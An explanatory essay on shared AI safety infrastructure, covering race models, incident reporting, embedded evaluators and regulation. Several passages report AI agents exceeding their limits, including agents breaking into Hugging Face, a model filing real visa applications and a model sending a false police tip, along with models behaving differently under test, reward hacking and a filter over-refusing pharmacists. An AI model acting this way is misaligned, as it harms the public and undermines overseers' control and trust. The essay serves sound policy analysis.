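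Safeguards also differ in how contributions combine. A common standard needs work from many participants, but a breakthrough in proving that software is safe might need only one successful team, which could then publish it. In other cases, safety depends on the *weakest link*. If four companies stop their models from helping to make biological weapons and a fifth doesn't, a terrorist will use the fifth company's model. The four careful companies would achieve almost nothing by spending more on their own filters. They would do more good by helping the fifth company or persuading a government to set a minimum standard.

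### A model of the race

Competition can also make companies less careful with their own AI systems. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

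A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By cutting safety a little, a team improves its chance of winning but makes its AI more dangerous if it would have won anyway. With *n* teams, these effects balance when

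*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With five teams, *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. No team can do better by changing its own choice, which makes this a *Nash equilibrium*.

The table gives the chance of disaster for *μ* = 2, using the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
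|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this model, having more teams or more hostility between them increases the danger. More surprisingly, so does knowing each other's capabilities. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, the level of hostility, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to cut safety so much.

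Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. Going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3% if capability matters much more than cutting corners (*μ* = 5), *e* is 0.5, and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

The AI industry differs from this model in several ways. The model has one finish line, but companies keep releasing new AI systems, and Askell and colleagues point out that the race may never end. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The model's teams also face no courts or customers and can't agree to slow down. The percentages therefore aren't forecasts, but they do show that a company can care about avoiding disaster and still run a large risk of one because it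 expects its rivals to be reckless.

The dangerous knowledge in the model is about capability, so the result is not a reason for companies to hide everything from each other. Knowing how careful a rival is could help companies keep an agreement, which the model leaves out. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

### When companies cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, identify five conditions that make a company more likely to develop AI responsibly when its rivals might not:

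- *High trust*: it is confident that the others will be careful.
- *Shared upside*: it gains a lot if everyone is careful.
- *Low exposure*: it loses little if it is careful and the others aren't.
- *Low advantage*: it gains little by cutting corners while the others are careful.
- *Shared downside*: it loses a lot if nobody is careful.

Suppose a careful company gets a payoff of 10 if its rival is careful too and 0 if the rival isn't. A careless company gets 8 if its rival is careful and 2 if the rival is also careless. Being careful is then the better choice only if the company thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. If fines or lost customers reduce the 8 to 4, anything above 25% is enough, so a modest penalty can make care the better choice even for a company that has less trust in its rival.

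In September 2026, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These steps may have improved trust, but endorsing a slower pace is easy, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

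A bigger obstacle is that a company has a lot to lose if it slows down alone just before selling shares. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading towards potentially record-breaking share offerings, though OpenAI had postponed its own beyond 2026.

Companies also need to know whether their rivals are keeping their word. If the five companies in the public-goods game play every year, and all stop contributing once anyone fails to, a company that holds back gains $4 million in the first year and loses $20 million in every later year. That gives each company a good reason to keep contributing, but only if the others would notice when it stopped. A missed payment is easy to notice, but carelessness is harder to detect.

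*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own safety policy, at which the company had promised to pause development until it had better controls. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. If outsiders can't tell whether a company has reached the point at which it promised to pause, its rivals can hardly know whether to pause too. This is a strong argument for embedded evaluators, even at companies that are already careful.

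### Who faces the risk, and who should reduce it

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For most questions, the experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk.

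They rated AI users and other members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but as at most moderately responsible for addressing them. They gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable too, mainly through lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. So developers have some reason to be careful, but other people would suffer most of the direct harm. This is closer to the game in which each company gets back $1 million than to the one in which it gets back $6 million.

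The experts also rated competition between developers as a separate risk. They estimated about a 17% chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new measures. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, their estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest reductions for any risk. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with higher initial estimates could fall further. Different experts may also have imagined different measures, since the survey didn't specify any.

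These probabilities may well be too high. In the survey, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and the financial threshold is much easier to reach. Some of the experts volunteered for the survey, and they may worry about AI more than their colleagues do. Forecasting tournaments, using a far stricter definition of catastrophe, have produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030.

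The answers about responsibility don't depend on those estimates. But those answers are partly moral opinions, and knowing about AI doesn't make someone an authority on who ought to pay. Even if developers are responsible, it takes a further argument to show that they must act together.

### A duty to act together

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed many cases in which each person does what is best for himself and everyone ends up worse off. Each commuter may get to work faster by driving than by taking the bus, but if they all drive, the traffic slows everyone down. Each soldier may be safer if he runs away, but if they all run, more of them die.

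Parfit showed that unselfish people can have the same problem. Suppose each parent can either help their own child or do somewhat more for other people's children. If every parent helps their own child, all the children may be worse off.

AI companies that are loyal to their own users could leave those users worse off than if the companies had worked on shared safety tools. Suppose each of five companies has one spare team of engineers, which could either prevent three accidents among the company's own users or build a shared tool that prevents one accident among each company's users. A loyal company would choose the first option, because it prevents more accidents among its own users. If all five companies do this, each company's users avoid three accidents. If all five build shared tools instead, each company's users avoid five, because they benefit from every company's tool.

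Parfit thought that people in such cases should consider what they do together. He also argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no noticeable difference by itself. So a developer can't excuse itself just by saying its contribution would be small. But Parfit's argument doesn't settle what a developer should do when nobody has set up anything to contribute to.

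The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues that an unorganised group can't have duties, because it can't make decisions. Saying that "the AI industry should share its incident reports" therefore gives no particular company a duty to do anything. But each member can have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that is able to act. If a swimmer is drowning and launching the lifeboat takes four people, a stranger on the beach can't rescue him alone, but she can run to the boat and call the others. Once they have organised themselves, the group has a duty to launch the boat.

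A developer in this position should offer to share incident reports if its rivals do the same, help design common tests and let outsiders check its work. If its rivals refuse, it has still done most of what Collins would ask. But a developer that won't even discuss a common system has failed in its duty, however good its own models are. The duty is limited by cost and by the chance of success, so nobody has to fund a body that is unlikely to achieve anything.

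### Free riders and fair play

Once a common system exists, refusing to contribute may also be unfair. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who restrict their freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls called this the duty of *fair play*. In his 1964 version, the duty applies only if the scheme is just and the person has accepted its benefits.

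A company clearly violates this principle if it chooses to use its rivals' incident reports to fix its own models but hides its own incidents.

Nozick objected that people can't create a debt by giving someone a benefit he didn't ask for. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns playing music and telling stories on it, each for one day a year. You have enjoyed listening from your window, but you never agreed to take part. Nozick thought you had no obligation to give up a day when your turn came.

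A developer could make the same objection if its rivals' care benefits it only by making customers trust AI more. It didn't ask for that benefit and can't easily refuse it. The political philosopher George Klosko replies that people can owe a fair share for benefits they didn't request if these are indispensable and worth the burden of providing them, as national defence may be. Some safety measures might qualify, but extra trust in chatbots probably doesn't.

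A better reply to the developer is that Nozick's listener isn't endangering anyone. If he stays at home on his day, his neighbours miss some music, but a developer that stays out of a common testing system may go on exposing strangers to a risk it can't measure properly by itself. It owes them protection because it created the hazard, whether or not it gained anything from its rivals' efforts. Nozick's objection is a good argument against charging a company for benefits it didn't request, but it doesn't give the company a right to impose risks.

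### Is compulsion justified?

Even if a company has a duty to contribute, it doesn't follow that a government may force it to. Nozick made the same point about duties of fair play. People have a duty to keep their promises to friends, but the police don't usually enforce that duty.

When each contribution returns $6 million to every company, a law requiring them all to contribute is fairly easy to defend. Every company would rather they all contribute than none do, but they can't get that outcome by acting separately. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for government help for much the same reason.

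When each company gets back only $1 million, the government has to justify compulsion by the need to protect the people at risk, as it does when it requires drivers to carry insurance. It can't claim to be helping the companies. That justification holds if the safeguard works and costs little compared with the harm it prevents. A law that requires companies to report serious incidents probably meets that standard, but one that makes them pay for a safety test nobody has validated may not.

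Fees should also depend on risk, since it would be hard to defend charging a frontier developer the same as a small firm that adapts an existing model for florists. And a government can't compel foreign companies to contribute. In the $6 million game, the arrangement can still work if the fifth company is foreign and doesn't contribute, because the four that must contribute still gain $14 million each. But it becomes a serious problem if the fifth can use the $10 million it saves to overtake them.

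### Could separate efforts be enough?

Companies already have reasons to be careful, since an accident can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. Pharmaceutical companies also race to bring drugs to market, but they don't usually compete by skipping safety trials.

Askell and colleagues also point out that the first company to market doesn't always win. Later companies can copy its research and learn from its mistakes, which makes speed less valuable. They add that assuming companies care only about profit may encourage them to behave that way. Some AI companies have slowed down on their own at some disadvantage to themselves, which a simple prisoner's dilemma would not predict. Anthropic delayed training a model, and OpenAI paused its own training after the Hugging Face break-in.

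Amodei thinks people underestimate his "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices, but he also says the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Both could happen at once, with companies competing on practices that outsiders can see and cutting corners on those they can't.

The main weakness of relying on markets is that most customers can't inspect an AI model, just as passengers can't inspect aviation software. Even the developer may not know how dangerous a model is, and many of the people the model could harm aren't customers. Drug trials don't do much to support relying on markets, since companies run them largely because regulators require them. Liability, where it works well, also depends on a shared institution, the courts. So companies' separate efforts are most likely to be enough for failures that users notice quickly, such as wrong answers about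 tax.

A mistake in a shared system can affect everyone who relies on it. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

Suppose five companies' models all have the same dangerous flaw. If each company has its own test, each test might have a 10% chance of missing the flaw. If the companies pooled their money for a shared test, that test might have only a 5% chance of missing it.

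| Testing system | Chance that at least one company misses the flaw | Chance that all five miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| One shared test | 5% | 5% |
| Both | about 2% | 1 in 2 million |

The shared test is much better if a single bad model is enough for a disaster, as with biological weapons. Separate tests are better if the main danger is that every model fails at once, for example where hospitals could switch from a faulty model to a sound one if any remained. The table assumes that the tests fail independently. This overstates the benefit of separate tests, because companies that hire similar people and use similar methods tend to overlook the same things.

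Using both shared tests and companies' own tests is safest, but only if companies keep running their own once a shared one exists. They may be tempted to stop, since a company that has passed the shared test can blame someone else if its model causes harm. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a global public good could dilute the responsibility of leading developers, and Saeri and colleagues warn that responsibility shared among many can become "responsibility held by none". A company that passes a shared test should therefore remain responsible for any harm its model causes.

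## How shared safety infrastructure can leave room for innovation

Most of the shared safeguards proposed for AI already exist in some form, though nearly all are voluntary and several began only in 2026. Some, such as free testing software, barely affect a developer's schedule, while outside evaluators need desks, staff time and access to company secrets.

### Common tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has offered its testing software, Inspect, for free since 2024. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to a model, and a method of scoring the results. Because these parts are separate, a researcher can run somebody else's tasks on a new model without rewriting them, and two laboratories that get different results can find out why.

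*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions that an international network of government institutes used Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot in a joint testing exercise. The licence lets anyone keep using and changing Inspect, even if the institute stops supporting it. Users must still pay for computing time and for someone who can interpret the results.

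MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, supplies finished tests. Its AILuminate benchmark sends a chatbot prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and grades it from poor to excellent. MLCommons keeps about half of the prompts private so that developers can't train a model to pass them. In October 2025 it added an early version of a test for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A hospital could use the grades to compare suppliers. These grades would have given little warning of the Hugging Face break-in, though, because the agents there were carrying out a long task and nobody had sent them a harmful prompt.

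A score also means little unless people know how the tester got it. An agent that fails at a task in an hour may succeed with a day and better tools. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that testers disclose which system they tested, what tools and resources it had, how they tried to bring out its abilities, and how they checked the results. This adds some paperwork, but the next tester doesn't have to guess how the test was done.

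### Incident and near-miss reports

The public AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone. Bucknall and colleagues point out that such databases rely on news articles, so they miss failures that never reach a journalist.

In October 2026, the US government began building an official channel for reporting AI incidents, after an episode described in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and a few days later it chose a defence official to design the process.

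The day after that appointment, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published ten recommended practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The paper defines a *control incident* as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator set. A *near miss* is an event that could foreseeably have become one. The visa applications seem to fit the first definition, even though nobody had hacked anything. If a stranger had hidden instructions on a web page telling the model to file the applications, the agencies would not treat the model's own behaviour as the primary cause.

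Developers who follow the guidance have to keep evidence, reconstruct what their agents did, find the cause and strengthen their controls before restarting. A careful developer would do most of this anyway. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the guidance is voluntary.

Existing laws leave gaps in how AI incidents are reported and investigated. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from an AI governance think tank, California officials said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. GovAI wants mandatory reporting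 to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use.

### Threat information and early access for defenders

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If OpenAI bans a criminal who was using its models to write malware, a warning to Google can stop him from switching to Google's models. Security staff and lawyers do most of this work.

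In September 2026 an OpenAI executive said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three also hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027. Arrangements like these don't help small developers who aren't members, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the members share. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre, an office where different organisations pool their warnings.

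Project Glasswing shares access to a model instead. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from public release because it was so good at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. This gave defenders a head start of about two months while everyone else waited.

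The main weakness of such a scheme is that somebody has to choose the defenders, and they could easily think of a big bank but overlook a volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of hospitals use. Anthropic is now holding back new models again, so selective access will probably become more common.

### Free tools for small firms

A company with ten employees would struggle to build its own system for detecting abuse. ROOST, short for Robust Open Online Safety Tools, is a nonprofit that launched in February 2025 with support from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others. It offers free software, including Osprey, which Discord built for itself. A firm can use Osprey to write rules, such as one that flags any account sending the same message to 500 strangers in an hour. Another tool, Coop, helps human reviewers work through the flagged cases.

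Anyone can download both without permission, and they cause no delay, but a firm that uses them needs somebody to install them, keep them running and review what they flag. Abusers can also read the code, though they can't see the rules a firm has written.

### Embedded evaluators

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outside testers want to work inside AI companies. Testers used to get a model shortly before release, which was too late to catch something like the Hugging Face incident. The risk also depends on a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent it runs internally.

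OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at training, tests and internal use, and check whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly.

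Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to talk to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

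Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad the pilots are happening with credible partners but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, because an employee who knows the company will hear about a conversation may decide not to start it, and employees are the people most likely to know where to look.

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to control what they publish, to have no other significant business with the company they evaluate, and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, which goes beyond a six-week visit, and detailed public reports at least every quarter.

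Evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff cause little delay, because they finish much of their work before the model is ready. The main burdens on the developer are staff time and the risk of a leak. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. This could also limit the burden, since a developer that claims to monitor all its agents has to show evaluators its monitoring, but not its plans for future products.

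### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

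The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which had no power to punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received about two million reports. The FAA pays for it and NASA runs it, as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin attendant describes what went wrong, including their own mistakes.
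2. NASA's analysts read the report and may telephone the reporter for details.
3. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the reporter.
4. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and returns the part of the form with the reporter's name on it, stamped with the date. It keeps no copy of that part.
5. The anonymous report may go into a public database, where researchers and airlines can search for patterns.

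The FAA can't use these reports to punish people, except for reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities. If the FAA learns about a violation in another way, such as from radar, it may record the violation. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the violation wasn't deliberate, the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years, and the stamped slip proves that they sent NASA a report within ten days.

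The immunity gives a pilot who has made a mistake a personal reason to report it quickly. It doesn't protect anyone who is reckless, and official investigators still examine every serious accident.

AI developers could copy several parts of this system. Whoever receives near-miss reports should have no power to punish the reporter, and should warn every developer that might have the same problem. Hoefer explains that companies would otherwise be cautious about reporting, because a candid report shows what engineers knew and when, which is evidence that someone suing the company would want. GovAI proposes trying out *safe harbours*, which protect those who report early and honestly.

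Anonymity would protect AI developers much less well than it protects pilots. A pilot is one of hundreds of thousands, while anyone could guess which of five frontier developers had lost control of a thousand agents. Companies also have no licence to lose, so immunity is worth less to them unless the law already threatens them with some penalty. Reports from individual engineers might be closer to the aviation model, though the engineers would need protection from their employers more than from the government.

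A reporting rule for AI also needs a rule about monitoring, because a developer may not notice what its agents have done. A pilot, by contrast, usually knows when he has nearly hit a mountain. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Anthropic detected it only in late September. If the reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, a company that never checks its logs will not have to report anything.

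Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, because an increase in reports might mean more failures or just more engineers reporting them.

### How companies share cyber threats

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 deals with a different obstacle, legal risk. A bank that discovers an attack can often help other banks by sharing details such as the address the attack came from, but its lawyers may worry about privacy suits or competition law. The act permits companies to share *cyber threat indicators*, technical details that help others recognise an attack, for security purposes. They must first remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat.

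In return, the act protects companies from lawsuits over the sharing and exempts them from competition law. The government also can't use the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities. Companies can exchange indicators directly, through an industry group, or through a federal system that passes them on automatically in a standard format. A bank's software can then block a hostile address within minutes, without anyone reading a report.

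The federal system has been a partial success at best. Government inspectors found that the number of indicators passing through it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major contributor stopped sharing. Industry seems to value the legal protection most. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks and utilities want it extended through 2035.

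AI companies can use the same approach for the addresses, accounts and payment details of people who misuse their models. It works less well for dangerous behaviour by a model, because there is no standard format for describing it and companies' safeguards differ. A description of a new jailbreak can also teach people how to use it. The act offers little protection to a company that wants to warn its rivals about a biologist's suspicious questions, because those questions aren't a cyber threat. Kitson reports that a bill in Congress would create a limited exemption from competition law for sharing data on biological threats.

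### Design choices and what they cost in safety

A developer will usually go ahead with a project if

(1 − *q*)*V* − *C* − *Lt* > 0,

where *V* is what the project is worth if it can start at once, *q* is the chance that a reviewer refuses it, *C* is the cost of the safety checks, *L* is the loss from each month of waiting, and *t* is the wait in months.

In an illustrative case, a small firm has a project worth $2 million if approved, loses $150,000 for each month it waits, and faces a 10% chance of refusal. If the checks cost $500,000 and take six months, the firm can still expect to gain $400,000. If they take a year, it would expect to lose $500,000 and would give up. A frontier developer with a $2 billion model and the same chance of refusal might lose $100 million a month. After a year's wait and $18 million of checks, it would still expect to gain $582 million, though each month of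 delay would cost it more than five times as much as all its checks.

A safeguard leaves room for useful work if it exempts projects that pose little danger, or keeps the cost, the wait and the chance of a mistaken refusal low. There are several ways to do this, and each reduces safety somewhat.

Safety rules can leave small firms room to innovate by applying only above a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's law starts at 10²⁶ and adds duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These thresholds exempt nearly all small firms, but a developer may train a model just below the line to avoid the checks, and better methods keep making smaller models more dangerous. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who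 showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A low-cost test of dangerous abilities for models somewhat below the line would catch some of these cases, and duties that increase gradually would give developers less reason to stay just below it.

Safety rules can set an outcome or prescribe a method. For example, a rule can require that test agents never reach the open internet without permission, or it can specify which containment software developers must use. Setting the outcome lets developers invent better containment methods. Prescribing the method makes compliance easier to check and is often cheaper for a small firm, which may not have an expert who can design its own solution. Outcome rules fail when nobody can measure the outcome. A rule that "the model must be honest" is hard to enforce because models can often detect tests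 and may behave differently in them. Regulators could set an outcome and also name one method they will accept as sufficient.

**Checks before or after release.** Checking products before release delays all of them, including the harmless ones, but checking afterwards can't protect the first victims. Checking afterwards is reasonable for harms that people can repair, but not for help with biological weapons. For frontier models, even a check before release can come too late, as it would have at Hugging Face. Checks during training suit these models better and needn't delay release much.

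A time limit on safety review works only if the regulator has enough staff to meet it. Suppose a regulator can review ten models a quarter and receives fifteen. If models go ahead automatically once the deadline passes, five a quarter get no review. If they have to wait, the queue grows by five every quarter. A reasonable compromise is to let low-risk models go ahead when the deadline passes and send high-risk ones to a senior official who must decide within days.

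Developers save time if California, the EU and others accept the same test results. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already describes a single process for assessing the risks that both California's and the EU's laws cover. But developers may choose the most lenient laboratory, and one laboratory's mistake could spread everywhere its results are accepted. Repeating a random tenth of the tests at another laboratory would discourage leniency at modest cost.

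Researchers who look for flaws in a model in good faith may break the company's terms of use or even the law, and they may keep quiet about what they find if they risk being sued. Protecting them doesn't slow developers down, but criminals can claim to be researchers too. Protection should therefore depend on whether researchers avoid other people's data, report the flaw privately, and give the company a fixed time to fix it before publishing.

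A regulator can let a few customers use a product under supervision before anyone has proved it safe for everybody. The EU's AI Act provides for such schemes, called regulatory sandboxes. They help new firms that can't get customers without evidence that only real use can provide. But those customers bear the risk, and a small trial is likely to miss rare failures. If a tool makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 cases, a trial with 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of missing it.

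A rule written for the models of 2026 may be pointless by 2029, and an expiry date forces lawmakers to review it. They can do so more sensibly if they wrote down what the rule was for. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) similarly recommends tying cyber incident reporting to stated public purposes.

But expiry dates can also end useful rules. The cyber threat-sharing law lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025, and a stopgap now keeps its protections in place only until 11 December 2026. *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that infrastructure operators want it renewed for another ten years. Companies can't build a sharing system on legal protections that might soon lapse. It would be better to keep short expiry dates for rules that burden companies and let legal protections run for a long time.

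### A start-up and a frontier developer in the same system

In a hypothetical example, a ten-person start-up spends $150,000 a month adapting an existing frontier model to warn hospital pharmacists about dangerous drug combinations, while a frontier developer trains the next general-purpose model. Both go through the same safety system. The figures used here for that system are illustrative and exclude any medical approval the start-up might need anyway.

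| Step | Medical start-up | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Determining the level of risk | Half a day, $500 | Two weeks during training, $200,000 |
| Common tests | One week, $15,000 | Four weeks during training, $5 million |
| Outside check | Two weeks, $20,000 | Embedded evaluators all year, $10 million |
| Official review | None, only a notice | Up to 30 days after training |
| Limited release | One hospital for eight weeks, $30,000 | Early access for defenders during the review |
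| Incident reporting for a year | $2,000 | $3 million |
| Total | $67,500, and about three weeks before first use | $18.2 million, and up to 30 days before release |

The start-up first fills in a short questionnaire on what its tool can do and who could get hurt. The answers put it in a low tier because it hasn't trained its own model and a pharmacist checks every warning. It doesn't have to test for hacking or weapons risks, since the company that supplied its model has already done so and those results count under the system. It uses free software to test the tool on 400 prescriptions, and an approved laboratory checks the work remotely.

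The company making the tool can start at one hospital after about three weeks, with pharmacists comparing the tool's warnings with their own judgement. Meeting the frontier developer's requirements instead would cost as much as the company spends in ten years. Even a free review would use up $900,000 in running costs if it took six months.

The frontier developer answers the same questionnaire and is placed in the top tier. Its evaluators test the model for dangerous abilities while training continues, and they can ask for a halt if its agents start to get around their controls. After training, officials have 30 days to object, and selected defenders use the model during that time to repair their software. The developer may well complain more about the 30 days than about the $18.2 million, since it loses $100 million a month.

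In the fifth week of the trial, a pharmacist notices that the tool has read micrograms as milligrams, a thousandfold error, and catches it before anyone is hurt. The start-up spends two hours on a near-miss report, and the reporting body removes the hospital's name and warns other firms that use the same model. Two of them find the same fault. The model's developer traces it to how the model handles scanned forms, which the developer's tests had never covered, and fixes it for everyone.

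The same system can also block legitimate work. The supplier's misuse filter refuses one in fifty of the start-up's questions, because a pharmacist's question about fatal doses looks much like a poisoner's. The start-up can apply for an exemption for verified medical users, and the supplier must answer within ten days. The exemption lets useful work continue, but it also gives poisoners a reason to pose as pharmacists, so the supplier should keep monitoring exempt accounts.

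A tool's tier could also become outdated. If the start-up later lets the tool change prescriptions without a pharmacist, the tool becomes much more dangerous even though the model is the same. The questionnaire therefore has to be repeated whenever the use changes.

### What developers and governments shouldn't share

Some safety information would help an attacker or a rival. Bucknall and colleagues examine when countries such as the United States and China could safely work together on AI safety research. They identify four risks of joint work: it might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

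They judge that the risks are easier to manage for verification and protocols than for infrastructure and evaluations. *Verification* here means confirming a claim about an AI system, and *protocols* are agreed procedures and standards. The differences within each area are at least as important:

| Area | Fairly safe to share | Riskier to share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A way to confirm how much computing power a training run used | Details of a data centre's hardware and security |
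| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Detailed practices that concern national security |
| Infrastructure | General testing software such as Inspect | Large computing clusters that a partner could misuse |
| Evaluations | Tests for false or biased answers | Methods of drawing out a model's full hacking abilities |

Testers need the methods in the last entry to find out how dangerous a model is, but a method that brings out a model's best performance in a test can also improve its performance elsewhere. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which testers use and developers later built into their products.

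Rivals have shared safety technology without giving away their other technology. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified cameras of limited resolution. Inspectors could similarly check AI data centres with tools that confirm one agreed fact and record nothing else.

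Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperation without weighing them against the benefits. Joint tests for biological weapons are among the riskiest work to share, but they might also prevent the most deaths. Two governments could therefore reasonably decide to run some of them under tight security.

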